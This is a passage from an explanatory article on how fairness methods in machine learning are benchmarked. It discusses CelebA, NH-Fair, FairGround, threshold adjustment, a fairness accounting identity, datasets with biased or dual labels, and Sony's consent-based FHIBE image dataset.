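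They then tested a fairness method that adds artificial faces to the training data. A program generates a face, then a second one with the same score for the target attribute and the opposite score for gender, so the target has no link to gender within these pairs. The table gives averages for each category when 160,000 pairs are added.

| Category | Average precision, ordinary | With added faces | TPR gap, ordinary | With added faces |
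|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistently labelled | 66.3% | 65.2% | 21.5 points | 16.5 points |
| Gender-dependent | 78.6% | 77.8% | 25.7 points | 23.4 points |
| Gender-independent | 83.9% | 83.0% | 16.7 points | 13.9 points |

The gap was largest for the gender-dependent attributes, and the method reduced it least for them. That makes sense if the annotators applied different standards to men and women, because a network can then match their labels only by taking gender into account. However, the margins of error are 3.5 to 5.2 points, so the differences in improvement between categories could be due to chance. A second experiment supports the explanation. When the researchers let the program represent each attribute differently for men and women, the gap for gender-dependent attributes fell from 21.4 to 17.2 points on the validation images, while the gap for gender-independent attributes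 barely changed.

The target can even affect which method looks best. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that learns a separate classifier for each gender and combines them. For attributes where neither gender supplied more than about 70% of the positive images, the new method had a smaller TPR gap (6.0 points against 7.0), though the difference is well within the margin of error. For more lopsided attributes, its gap was larger (23.9 points against 14.9). A paper that tested only smiling, where women supply 65% of the positive images, could therefore reach a different conclusion from one that tested only blond hair, where they supply 94%.

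A network must also be able to detect the sensitive attribute to exploit it. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained networks on images in which two attributes always occurred together, then separated the attributes to see which one the network had learned. Gender was easier to learn than every other attribute they tried except glasses and hats. "Young" was harder than most, so a CelebA test with age as the sensitive attribute offers a weaker shortcut. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) uses this principle to check its own approach, with a task of telling animals from plants where the groups are Asia and Europe. The continent is too hard to infer to be a practical shortcut.

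### Is this a test of fairness?

CelebA suits experiments on shortcuts because it is large, every image has labels for both attributes, and researchers can vary a correlation without changing the task, as in the cheekbone experiment. Its photographs are also real, unlike the images in Waterbirds, another common dataset for such tests. Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by pasting pictures of birds onto land or water backgrounds, with 95% of the training birds on the matching background. *SpurLens* (2025), which looks for shortcuts in models that handle both text and images, points out that such a model may fail on Waterbirds because the images are artificial, regardless of the background.

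The blond-hair test on CelebA measures whether a method can stop a network from using a shortcut, in this case gender, that the researcher has named in advance. A program that mistakes a blond man's hair for brown harms nobody in any obvious way. No one gains or loses an opportunity through its answer, and the shortage of blond men in CelebA isn't an injustice that the program makes worse. The test is useful because a network could use gender in the same way in a task with consequences, but success on hair colour doesn't establish that a method would succeed there.

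Predicting "Attractive" seems closer to a real decision, such as which photographs a dating site shows first, but the label records only the annotators' taste. Many people would also object to being rated at all, even by a program with equal true positive rates for men and women. Predicting "Smiling" is easier to defend as a test. A camera that waits for everyone to smile would work worse for men if it often missed their smiles. This harm is small but real, and CelebA has enough smiling men to measure it.

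### The NH-Fair benchmark

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared 13 methods on seven image datasets, with wavy hair as the target for CelebA. Their benchmark, NH-Fair, tests whether a method can reduce disparities without making results worse for either group than ordinary training does.

Five of the methods change the training data. RandAugment applies random changes such as rotations, Mixup blends pairs of images, and resampling evens out the groups. Bias Mimicking selects images so that the label and the sensitive attribute are no longer linked, and FIS adds the images it expects to help most. The other eight change the training or the finished model:

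- Decoupled classifiers treat each group separately.
- LAFTR trains the network against an opponent that tries to guess the sensitive attribute.
- FSCL brings together the representations of people who have the same label but belong to different groups.
- GapReg and MCDP add a penalty for unfairness.
- Group DRO works as described above.
- DFR retrains only the last layer, on balanced data.
- OxonFair adjusts the finished model's predictions.

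Researchers often tune a new method carefully and compare it with a baseline they have tuned less. Tan and colleagues tried 100 to 200 combinations of settings for each method, including ordinary training, on each dataset, and averaged the final results over five runs. This took more than 10,000 hours on high-end GPUs.

The table's last column shows how many methods beat ordinary training on both accuracy and equalized odds, by any margin. OxonFair can't handle FairFace's seven categories. For the two medical datasets, the accuracy columns show AUC.

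| Dataset | Label | Sensitive attribute | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy gap | Methods better on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Wavy hair | Gender | 86.6% | 6.8 points | 0 of 13 |
| UTKFace | Gender | Race | 92.8% | 2.3 points | 0 of 13 |
| FairFace | Race | Gender | 66.8% | 0.9 points | 0 of 12 |
| Facet | Visible face | Gender | 67.6% | 4.3 points | 5 of 13 |
| HAM10000 | Malignant skin lesion | Age | 88.4% | 4.1 points | 2 of 13 |
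| Fitzpatrick17k | Malignant skin condition | Skin type | 89.7% | 2.9 points | 6 of 13 |
| Waterbirds | Land bird or waterbird | Background | 85.6% | 2.9 points | 10 of 13 |

CelebA had the largest accuracy gap, but the men in it are easier to classify to begin with, as the women are in Adult. A program that always answered "not wavy" would be right for about 86% of the men and 55% of the women.

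The count in the last column is strict, and some methods greatly improved fairness on CelebA while losing a little accuracy. GapReg cut the equalized odds difference from 18.1 to 6.1 points and lost only one point of accuracy. MCDP cut the demographic parity difference from 32.8 to 6.9 points, but its accuracy fell to 80.3%. Even a perfect classifier would have a parity difference of about 30 points, so MCDP could reach 6.9 only by contradicting many of the labels.

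Group DRO worked well on blond men in Sagawa and colleagues' study, but in NH-Fair it narrowed the accuracy gap by only half a point and widened the equalized odds difference to 21.3 points. These results don't conflict, because the studies define the worst group differently. NH-Fair uses whichever gender has lower accuracy overall, while Sagawa and colleagues used a rare combination of gender and hair colour.

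Tuning mattered as much as the choice of method. On CelebA, ordinary training had an accuracy gap of 7.9 points with Adam, a popular algorithm for adjusting a network's parameters, and 6.8 points with SGD, another such algorithm. This 1.1-point difference is larger than the 0.9-point improvement over the tuned baseline from GapReg, the best method on this measure. Researchers who used SGD for their own method and Adam for the baseline could therefore report progress that came entirely from the algorithm.

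Tan and colleagues conclude that most fairness methods don't significantly outperform well-tuned ordinary training once accuracy is taken into account. They recommend trying data augmentation first, because RandAugment was the only method they classed as improving results for both groups on all seven test sets. On CelebA, its advantage was 0.15 points of accuracy, less than the usual variation between runs. DFR also seemed to help both groups on all seven validation sets, but it did so on only two test sets.

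They also warn that datasets built around spurious correlations, such as Waterbirds, may be too simple and make fairness methods look better than they are. Ten methods succeeded on Waterbirds and none on CelebA, which supports the warning, although six also succeeded on Fitzpatrick17k. Part of the contrast comes from a weak baseline. Tan and colleagues' main comparison considered only SGD and Adam, but ordinary training with Adagrad reached 87.8% on Waterbirds with a smaller equalized odds difference. Only three of the 13 methods beat that on both measures, though they might also have improved with Adagrad.

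The benchmark classifies CelebA as a dataset with socially meaningful groups because its sensitive attribute is gender. But the blond-hair test has the same structure as Waterbirds, so the warning applies to the test too.

Wavy hair is a questionable target for a different reason. Ramaswamy and colleagues classed it as inconsistently labelled and cautioned that classifiers trained on such attributes may behave erratically. Tan and colleagues also appear to have split CelebA at random, so the same celebrity could appear in both the training and test data. The official split prevents this.

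The benchmark also includes large models that answer questions about images without training on the task. On UTKFace, the largest model from each of four families was about 97% accurate, more accurate than the trained networks. On CelebA, Llama 4 Scout reached 83.7%, Gemma 3 27B 74.0%, Qwen2.5-VL 72B 68.8% and LLaVA-1.6 34B 44.8%, while always answering "no" would score about 68%. All four are much less capable than today's leading models. The low CelebA scores may also partly reflect a difference between what the models classify as wavy hair and what the dataset labels as wavy.

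Tan and colleagues describe the results as broadly consistent when they reworded the question, with a few exceptions. In one exception, Gemma 3 12B had an accuracy gap of 1.8 points between men and women when asked whether the person was wavy-haired, and 23.6 points when told to classify the hair texture as wavy or non-wavy. Its overall accuracy was higher with the second wording (74.8%, up from 66.2%), so someone who chose the wording by accuracy would have picked the one with the much larger gap.

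## Do fairness methods keep their rank when the data change?

A method can rise or fall in a ranking simply because different people end up in the test set. Adult has about 1,770 women with incomes above $50,000, so a test set made of a random fifth of the rows contains about 350 of them, along with about 1,980 high-earning men. Suppose that a classifier identifies 55% of those women and 60% of those men. The standard error of the gap is

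$$\sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{354} + \frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{1984}} \approx 0.029$$

The 95% confidence interval is therefore 5 points plus or minus 5.6, so the true gap could be more than 10 points or could slightly favour women. The test set has nearly 10,000 people, but about 85% of the variance comes from those 350 women.

Testing two methods on the same people makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that a fairness method finds 17 more of the 354 women than an ordinary classifier and leaves the predictions for men unchanged, so the gap shrinks by 4.8 points. If each method had its own random test set of this size, the margin of error on that change would be 7.9 points, and the improvement could easily be luck. With a shared test set, most of the luck cancels out, because a woman who is hard to classify tends to be hard for both methods. Only the women on whom the methods disagree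 matter. If the fairness method finds 24 women whom the other misses, and misses 7 whom the other finds, the margin of error is

$$1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{24 + 7 - 17^2/354}}{354} \approx 3.0 \text{ points}$$

and the improvement is probably real.

This calculation treats both classifiers as fixed. Training them again on a different four-fifths of the data would change their predictions and might change which one ranks higher. Repeating the whole experiment with new splits measures that variation. But an average over 100 splits can look much more precise than it is, because every split draws on the same 1,770 women. Testing each of them exactly once would still leave a margin of error of about 2.5 points on the gap.

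In *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) gave an early warning that results can be unstable. They ran four fairness methods and four ordinary classifiers on five datasets, including Adult, with ten random splits of each. No method was both fairer and more accurate than the others on every dataset, and a single method's results varied widely between splits. On Adult, one method seemed to offer the best balance of accuracy and fairness between men and women, but its fairness varied so much between splits that they thought it might be a poor choice.

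Data preparation also affected the results. With a support vector machine (a type of classifier), one of the four methods was consistently more accurate when the data divided race into white and non-white than when they kept the full list of categories. Feffer, Hirzel and colleagues, in *Searching for Fairer Machine Learning Ensembles*, also report that the effect of fairness methods is often unstable across splits of the data, and look for combinations of models that would make it more stable.

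### A test on 44 datasets

Five datasets are too few to show whether a method's rank carries over to new data. Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) tested this on a much larger scale in *Bias Begins with Data*. They built FairGround, a collection of 44 tabular datasets with software that downloads and prepares each one in a documented way. The datasets range from 118 rows to over 3.2 million.

FairGround counts each version of a dataset separately, so its 44 datasets are somewhat less varied than the number implies. They include all four Bank Marketing files, four versions of German Credit and ten datasets from folktables. The 44 come from 22 sources, three of which are artificial data. Nearly 60% of the datasets come from the United States.

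The researchers tested each sensitive attribute alone and, for datasets with fewer than four such attributes, each pair as well. This gave 136 scenarios. In each one, they compared a plain logistic regression with seven fairness methods.

| Method | Stage | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Learned fair representations (LFR) | Pre-processing | Describes people by their similarity to a few prototypes |
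| Disparate impact remover | Pre-processing | Shifts each feature so that its distribution matches across groups |
| Adversarial debiasing | In-processing | Trains a classifier against an opponent that tries to guess the group |
| Meta-algorithm | In-processing | Trains a classifier to satisfy a chosen fairness criterion |
| GerryFair | In-processing | Looks for unfairness across many overlapping subgroups |
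| Grid search reduction | In-processing | Trains many reweighted models and picks one |
| Group-specific thresholds | Post-processing | Gives each group its own cut-off |

With five random splits per scenario, the experiment produced 136 × 8 × 5 = 5,440 models. Simson and colleagues measured each model's performance by its F1 score and balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate). They measured fairness by the demographic parity difference and the TPR gap, which they again call equalized odds difference.

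No method was consistently best. LFR, grid search and adversarial debiasing tended to rank well, but their positions varied considerably between scenarios. LFR sometimes failed to produce a usable model, and adversarial debiasing often reduced accuracy a lot. A ranking by fairness alone can hide these problems, because a classifier that gives everyone the same prediction has no gap between groups.

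Many of the methods also had little effect, with a large share of the scores within 0.01, or one percentage point, of those of the plain logistic regression. A ranking still orders these results, so a method can move several places because of differences far smaller than the margin of error in the Adult example.

The choice of datasets can determine which methods ever come first. Across the full collection, each of the seven methods had the smallest TPR gap on at least one dataset. On the three datasets that fairness researchers use most (Adult, COMPAS and German Credit), the disparate impact remover, GerryFair and the post-processing method never came first on either fairness measure, so someone who tested only on those datasets might have dismissed these three methods.

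This extends the team's 2024 case study of Bank Marketing, in which fairness rankings had a mean correlation of 0.04 across scenarios. That study varied the preparation of one dataset, while FairGround prepares every dataset by the same rules, so inconsistent preparation can't explain its unstable rankings.

### Which properties of the data matter?

For each method, Simson and colleagues also trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict its results from properties of the dataset such as its size, its missing values and the difference in base rates between groups. The forests explained a substantial part of the variation in the results.

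For every method, an influential property in the forests' predictions of the change in the TPR gap was how accurately another random forest could guess the sensitive attribute from the remaining features. In Adult, for example, the words "husband" and "wife" reveal many people's sex. A plausible explanation is that an ordinary model can treat groups differently only if its features contain information about group membership. If they don't, a fairness method has less to correct. Differences in base rates mattered a great deal for some methods and hardly at all for others. For adversarial debiasing, the share of columns with whole numbers or yes-or-no values mattered more than how well the features revealed the group.

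These importance scores show which properties helped the prediction, but not whether a higher value of a property made a method work better or worse. Several scenarios can also come from the same dataset, so the forests might predict less well on data from an unfamiliar source. Choosing a fairness method for a new dataset on this basis would be premature.

### Two errors in earlier comparisons

FairGround's results suggest that the best method depends on the data. Cruz and Hardt (2023) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, where threshold adjustment matched or beat every other method they tried. They argue that two errors in earlier papers made threshold adjustment look worse than it is.

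The first error is comparing methods built on different underlying models. If a new method uses a better model than the threshold adjustment it is compared with, its advantage may come from that model rather than from how the method handles fairness.

The second is comparing methods that reach different levels of fairness. Researchers usually apply threshold adjustment so that error rates match exactly, whereas most pre-processing and in-processing methods leave some disparity. Exact equality lowers accuracy. It can force a classifier to make some decisions at random, because there may be no pair of ordinary cut-offs, one for each group, that gives the groups the same true and false positive rates. A method that leaves a gap of 5 points avoids much of this loss, so its higher accuracy doesn't show that it is better.

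To remove the second error, Cruz and Hardt wrote a version of threshold adjustment that allows a chosen amount of disparity, $r$. It finds the most accurate cut-offs that keep the equalized odds difference (here the larger of the two gaps) at or below $r$ for every pair of groups. Linear programming, a standard technique, usually solves this within seconds.

They addressed the first error with a procedure they call unprocessing. It takes a model trained with a fairness method and picks the cut-offs that make it most accurate, ignoring fairness. The resulting accuracy shows how good the model's underlying scores are. The following example uses invented numbers.

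| Classifier | Accuracy | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary model | 81% | 20 points |
| B: model trained with a fairness method | 78% | 5 points |
| B after unprocessing | 80% | 19 points |
| A with cut-offs adjusted to allow 5 points | 79% | 5 points |

At first, neither A nor B is better on both measures. Unprocessing shows that A has the better scores (81% against 80%). When A's cut-offs are adjusted to allow the same disparity as B, A is also more accurate than B.

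Ordinary models barely change when unprocessed. If a score is calibrated within each group, it gives a person's chance of being truly positive whatever their group. Selecting that person is worthwhile when the expected cost of a wrong selection is lower than that of a miss. If the two errors cost $c_{FP}$ and $c_{FN}$, the best cut-off for every group is

$$t = \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}$$

which is 0.5 when both errors are equally bad. Group-specific cut-offs therefore add nothing to the accuracy of a well-calibrated model, and ordinary training tends to produce one.

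### What 11,000 models showed

Cruz and Hardt tested four types of ordinary model and five fairness methods, in 20 combinations. The fairness methods were LFR, ExpGrad, grid search, a pre-processing method that removes correlations with the sensitive attribute, and FairGBM, which builds fairness constraints into gradient boosting. They trained each combination 50 times with randomly chosen settings, which gave 1,000 models per experiment. Five of the 11 experiments used the folktables tasks with four racial groups, five used the same tasks with only white and Black people, and one used a medical survey with 49,075 records.

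In each experiment, they unprocessed all 1,000 models on validation data and picked the most accurate, without regard to fairness. They then adjusted that model's cut-offs to allow different amounts of disparity, in steps of one percentage point, and compared the results with all 1,000 original models on separate test data. In every experiment, the adjusted model was at least as accurate as any original model with the same disparity, within the 95% confidence intervals.

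LFR, which tended to rank well in FairGround, did badly here. It could greatly reduce the disparity only by losing a lot of accuracy. ExpGrad and FairGBM were the best of the five fairness methods. ExpGrad took at least ten times as long to train as an ordinary gradient-boosted model, while adjusting cut-offs added little training time.

However, on three of the five folktables tasks with four racial groups, the most accurate model after unprocessing had been trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that the extra computation may have helped, and cite other work in which fairness constraints improved learning from noisy labels. A developer who wants the best model to adjust may therefore need to try some fairness methods.

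The experiments also show that benchmark results depend heavily on how the groups are defined. On ACSIncome, the most accurate model had an equalized odds difference of 38 points across four racial groups but 16 between white and Black people. On ACSMobility and ACSEmployment, the difference between white and Black people was below 1 point before any adjustment. Cruz and Hardt advise against using those two tasks with two groups, since almost any method would look fair on them.

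### Why threshold adjustment might be hard to beat

The result supports Ding and colleagues' conjecture in *Retiring Adult* that no method for achieving demographic parity or equal error rates would outperform threshold adjustment on the folktables tasks, provided that the adjustment started from the best available ordinary model.

Their reasoning relies on the Bayes optimal predictor, which gives each person's true probability of a positive label given the recorded features. No model can predict the label more accurately from those features. A 2016 theorem shows that if an ordinary model is close to this limit, adjusting its cut-offs is close to the best that any method can do. Ding and colleagues believe that well-tuned combinations of decision trees come close to the limit on census data, though nobody knows exactly how close.

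More recent theory is consistent with this: *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) proves that, for a wide range of fairness measures, the best possible trade-offs come from applying group-specific cut-offs to each person's probability of success. The result describes the decisions themselves, so it holds whatever kind of method produced them. The paper includes an in-processing method that ends up applying different cut-offs to different groups even though it has no access to the sensitive attribute.

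A rule that is optimal in this sense isn't always acceptable. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) summarises earlier proofs that when the criterion is equal precision across groups, the best rule for a group can be an upper cut-off, so a decision-maker could satisfy the criterion by selecting the people in one group who are least likely to succeed.

Cruz and Hardt tested the conjecture only for error rates, not for demographic parity. The national comparison in *Retiring Adult* is consistent with the conjecture for demographic parity, since threshold adjustment was both more accurate than LFR and much closer to parity, but LFR is a weak baseline. Moritz Hardt helped to invent threshold adjustment and is an author of both papers. The code and detailed results for the 11,000 models are public, so sceptics can check them.

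### Can both findings be right?

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they address different questions. Simson and colleagues ranked methods on individual measures, mostly using the methods as they come in a software package. Cruz and Hardt searched extensively for the best underlying model, then asked which method was most accurate at a given level of disparity. A method can have the smallest gap in a FairGround scenario because it gives up more accuracy than the others.

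The models also differed. FairGround used logistic regression for its pre-processing and post-processing methods. In Cruz and Hardt's experiments, none of the models based on logistic regression came near the best trade-offs, and the theorem guarantees little for cut-offs applied to mediocre scores. Some FairGround datasets are also very small. The smallest has 118 people, too few to choose reliable cut-offs for each group.

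FairGround may not have tested ordinary threshold adjustment. The paper's text describes its post-processing method as group-specific thresholds, but one of its tables calls it "CalibratedEqOdds", the name of a different method in AIF360. That method replaces the scores of some randomly chosen people, and is meant to equalise one type of error across groups while keeping scores calibrated within each group. The difference could matter because, in Angelozzi and Arcolezi's tests on artificial data, post-processing reduced disparities more than other types of method did, but the calibrated version was the least predictable of the three post-processing methods tested.

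The choice of performance measure can also change how methods compare. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) reports that threshold adjustment lowered accuracy in the worst-served group by 13.3 points on average, but balanced accuracy by only 3.2. Threshold adjustment used cut-offs chosen to maximise balanced accuracy, while the rival methods kept their default cut-offs. On data like Adult, where most people have a negative label, a method that finds more of the positives will often lose ordinary accuracy even as its balanced accuracy improves.

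Threshold adjustment on a strong model is therefore the baseline that other methods need to beat on large tabular datasets when the aim is to equalise error rates and the developer is allowed to use each person's group. There is less evidence for other settings. Cruz and Hardt didn't test Adult, Bank Marketing, text or images, and their confidence intervals were widest on the medical survey, which is about the same size as Adult. Other researchers have constructed examples in which threshold adjustment is not optimal. In NH-Fair's test on CelebA, the method that adjusts a trained model's predictions didn't beat well-tuned ordinary training on both accuracy and equalized odds.

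### An accounting identity for fairness

Even a stable ranking on one metric could mislead if the top method made another kind of unfairness worse. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) shows that this trade-off is often unavoidable. The result applies to any score $Z$ that is calibrated over the whole population, even if it is too high for one group and too low for the other.

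They measure two kinds of unfairness between groups $G=1$ and $G=0$. Miscalibration, $\delta_C$, is the difference in outcomes between members of the two groups who have the same score. Imbalance, $\delta_B$, is the difference in scores between members who have the same outcome. Both are weighted sums that give more weight to scores or outcomes that are common and include many people from both groups. For a yes-or-no label, the two always add up to a fixed total:

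$$\delta_B + \delta_C = \text{MSE}(Z) \times \big[ P(G=1 \mid Y=1) - P(G=1 \mid Y=0) \big]$$

MSE (mean squared error) is the average squared difference between a person's score and their label (1 or 0). The part in square brackets depends only on the data, so a fairness method can't change it.

The proof divides up the covariance between label and group, a measure of how strongly they are related. Splitting it by score, and using calibration, gives

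$$\text{Cov}(Y, G) = \delta_C + \text{Cov}(Z, G)$$

Splitting the last term by outcome gives

$$\text{Cov}(Z, G) = \delta_B + \text{Cov}\big(E[Z \mid Y],\, E[G \mid Y]\big)$$

Combining the two shows that $\delta_B + \delta_C$ equals the part of the relationship between label and group that the scores do not capture. With a yes-or-no label, that part is the mean squared error times the difference in square brackets. The total is zero only if the model makes no errors or the base rates are equal, which implies the known conflict between calibration and equal error rates.

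The identity also holds for a classifier with only yes-or-no outputs. Everyone it selects gets the overall precision as a score, and everyone it rejects gets the share of rejected people who were truly positive. The table applies this to the 100 men and 100 women in the first section's example, before and after women get a lower cut-off. Gaps are the women's rate minus the men's.

| | Before | After |
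|---|---|---|
| True positive rate gap | −20.0 points | 0 points |
| False positive rate gap | −4.1 points | +1.4 points |
| Precision gap | −20.0 points | −32.9 points |
| Gap in share of rejected people who were truly positive | −4.1 points | −6.2 points |
| Imbalance, $\delta_B$ (× 1,000) | −10.74 | +1.77 |
| Miscalibration, $\delta_C$ (× 1,000) | −15.63 | −29.57 |
| Total (× 1,000) | −26.37 | −27.80 |

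The adjustment removed the TPR gap but widened the precision gap from 20 to 33 points. The total also grew slightly, because the classifier became less accurate. The adjusted classifier would rank first by TPR gap and last by precision gap.

Whether a minus sign means that women are worse off depends on the metric. A lower true positive rate means that the classifier overlooks a larger share of qualified women than of qualified men. Lower precision means that the women it selects are less likely to qualify than the men it selects, so by that standard it is more lenient towards women. Elzayn and Goldin call the sum a "total unfairness budget", but it combines disparities that different people would object to.

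The total is also a poor measure of how badly a small group is treated. In Adult, women are 15% of the people with high incomes and 39% of the others, a difference of 24 points. In the version of Bank Marketing with 30,488 rows, clients under 25 are about 5% of those who signed up and 2.5% of the rest, a difference of less than 3 points. For the same mean squared error, the total is therefore several times smaller in Bank Marketing. This is largely because few of its clients are under 25, and the total gives little weight to a large gap that affects few people.

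Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on Adult with sex as the sensitive attribute, on Bank Marketing with age, and on COMPAS and German Credit. They first trained four types of model on more and more features. As the models became more accurate, the total shrank, as the formula predicts. Since the identity is a theorem, this result mainly shows that it holds closely enough in samples of ordinary size.

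The second experiment, which is more informative about rankings, tested ExpGrad with five fairness criteria, four methods from AIF360, and a logistic regression with a penalty on imbalance. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase the other. They also tended to reduce accuracy, which made the total larger. As the penalty on imbalance grew stronger, imbalance fell and miscalibration rose. Friedler and colleagues had seen a similar pattern on Adult in 2018. Each method traded equal true positive rates against an equal share of positives among the people it rejected, and the balance between the two varied by method.

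So among methods with the same mean squared error, a better score on imbalance always comes with an equal and opposite change in miscalibration. A ranking by TPR gap partly reflects which kind of unfairness each method was designed to reduce. The identity doesn't make all methods equivalent, since they can differ in accuracy and opposite gaps can cancel out in the total. It also leaves out some metrics, such as demographic parity. The result doesn't apply to scores that are poorly calibrated overall, and poor calibration can occur when a model trained in one place or year is used in another.

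## What would make comparisons of fairness methods more trustworthy?

Researchers can either find better data or use the existing data more carefully. Better data might have more accurate labels, self-reported sensitive attributes, or a known amount of bias. Using existing data carefully takes much less effort, but it can't fix a label that records the wrong thing.

### Two labels for the same person

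A method that corrects for biased labels looks inaccurate if researchers score it against those labels. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a course, and 50 of each pass. Before the exam, their teachers correctly predict which men will pass, but expect only 30 of the 50 successful women to do so. If researchers use the teachers' predictions as labels, a method that correctly predicts that the other 20 women will pass is marked wrong on all 20.

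| | Accuracy against teachers' predictions | Accuracy against real results | Demographic parity difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that copies the teachers | 100% | 90% | 20 points |
| Classifier that predicts every result correctly | 90% | 100% | 0 points |

The fairer classifier is also the more accurate one when measured against the real results. A researcher who had only the teachers' predictions would conclude that fairness lowers accuracy by 10 points.

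Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, compared several fairness methods on SchoolPerformance, a dataset of 856 rows with two labels each. One label is a person's guess about how a student would do at school, and the other is the student's actual result. They trained models on the guesses and averaged the results over five random splits. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the guesses, as in most published comparisons, but more accurate when measured against the actual results. The methods with the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the guesses did worse on the actual results.

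This is direct evidence that biased labels can reverse a ranking, but it comes from one small dataset. If a fifth of the rows were used for testing, the margin of error on a single accuracy figure would be more than 6 points. Defrance and colleagues also acknowledge that the actual results probably contain some bias. Of the four datasets, only CelebA has anything similar, in the corrected labels for "mouth slightly open".

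*ABCFair* is a program for repeating a comparison under different definitions of fairness. It compares each group's rate of positive predictions with the overall rate and reports the largest deviation. On a folktables task about public health insurance, an ordinary model had a deviation of about 5% when Defrance and colleagues divided people into two groups, 17% when they considered several attributes separately, and 48% when they combined the attributes into smaller groups.

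The results also depended on whether methods were judged on rankings or on decisions. Threshold adjustment produces yes-or-no decisions, so it ranked people poorly, with an AUC of about 69% against 81% for the ordinary model. Judged on decisions, it was one of only two methods that could keep the deviation within 10% on every attribute considered separately. Its accuracy was 77.5%, against 78.8% for the ordinary model. The other method, ExpGrad, was only 49.6% accurate at that limit.

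### Adding a known bias

Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, created a second label themselves. They began with student records in which men and women passed at similar rates, treated those records as fair, and then added bias. One way was to lower the scores of one group:

$$S_b = S - \beta \cdot A \cdot \text{scale} + N$$

Here $S$ is a student's original score, $A$ is 1 for members of the disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the bias. The scale is half the range of the scores, and $N$ is random noise. Students whose new score falls below the pass mark count as having failed.

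In other versions, the researchers kept the labels and removed people from the data. In the most extreme version, they removed successful members of the disadvantaged group and unsuccessful members of the other group.

They trained models on the biased data with eight fairness methods, then tested them on both the biased and the original data. The table shows the results for three of the methods on records of 7,040 students from an online course. Massaging changes borderline training labels until both groups have the same base rate. The reject-option method changes the predictions the model is least certain about, here to bring the groups closer to demographic parity.

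| Method | With biased labels | With people removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reject option | Looked poor on the biased data but was among the two best on the original data | Created a bias against the advantaged group |
| Massaging | Looked good on the biased data but was much less accurate on the original data | Created a bias against the advantaged group |
| Deleting the sensitive attribute | Looked good on the biased data but was much less accurate on the original data | Improved both fairness and accuracy on the original data |

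The best fairness method depends on how the bias arose, which researchers rarely know for real datasets. Adult may have both biased labels, since they come from simulated tax returns, and a biased sample, since its income condition may have excluded many wives.

Legast and colleagues found no trade-off between accuracy and fairness on the original data, partly because of the data they chose. If men and women pass at nearly the same rate, a classifier that predicts the results well will have almost no demographic parity difference. The finding wouldn't carry over to Bank Marketing, where the age groups sign up at different rates. The added bias is also simpler than real prejudice, because it lowers everyone's score by the same amount, apart from noise.

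They found that randomly removing members of the disadvantaged group did little harm beyond making the dataset smaller, while biased labels did a lot. Collecting more rows about a group therefore won't help much if the labels are wrong.

### The search for a European alternative

Legast, Koutsoviti-Koumeri and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of Potential New Benchmark for Fairness Evaluation in Europe*, looked for a replacement for Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. They wanted a freely available tabular dataset about Europeans, no more than 25 years old, with a label that was clearly good or bad for the person. A catalogue of over 200 fairness datasets listed 22 tabular datasets with such a label. Fourteen came from the United States and three from Europe. One of the three European datasets was too old, and another required permission to use.

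The only remaining candidate was Student Performance, which covers students at two Portuguese secondary schools. Bank Marketing is also Portuguese and recent enough, but it wasn't among the three European candidates, perhaps because a sales call isn't clearly good or bad for a client.

They then applied one fairness method, the meta-algorithm that FairGround also includes, at increasing levels of strictness. On Adult, it reduced the gaps between men and women. On COMPAS, it widened the gaps at most settings and reduced them only at the strictest. On 649 students from the Portuguese-language classes, the ordinary model already had almost no demographic parity difference or TPR gap between boys and girls, and the method never improved on that model.

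A dataset with no gap can't show which methods are good at closing one. Grouping the students by age gives a larger gap, but most of the older students have failed before, and past failure is a reasonable basis for predicting their results.

SchoolPerformance comes from the same student data, which Legast, Calders and Fouss also used. Some of the evidence that the trade-off can disappear is therefore based on the same few hundred Portuguese students.

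### Photographs taken with consent

Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), an alternative to CelebA, contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, *Nature*, November 2025). The people photographed signed consent forms and can withdraw at any time. They reported their own pronouns, age, ancestry, skin tone and hair colour, whereas CelebA's annotators judged people from their photographs.

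The detailed labels can help explain why results differ between two datasets. Models that detect people in photographs were more accurate for people with darker skin on FHIBE, but for people with lighter skin on an older dataset called FACET. Xiang and colleagues found that one model did better when more of the body was visible. Among FHIBE images with many visible body parts, its accuracy didn't differ significantly by skin tone. A researcher with only one of the two datasets might have attributed the difference in accuracy to skin tone alone.

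Collecting data this way is expensive. The team paid about $308,500 for 28,703 images and another $450,000 for quality checks, legal work and a data platform, not counting the time of 25 staff. They rejected nearly two-thirds of the images, so collection cost about $30 per image they kept. At that rate, a dataset as large as CelebA would cost about $6 million to collect.

Some people may also have submitted photographs of others for the money. The team removed 3,848 suspicious images, then searched online for a random 400 of the remaining people and found 14. They removed those too, but estimate that about 3.5% of those left are suspicious cases, so even FHIBE can't guarantee that everyone consented.

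*Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) requires users to register and prohibits them from training models on the images, except to develop methods for detecting or reducing bias. It also prohibits them from inferring anyone's gender or race. It is unclear whether the ban on inference rules out fairness methods such as LAFTR, which involve guessing the sensitive attribute.

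When someone withdraws consent, Sony replaces that person's images in FHIBE, and users must delete the old version of the dataset. Later researchers may be unable to repeat an experiment on the same data, so papers that use FHIBE should state which version they used.

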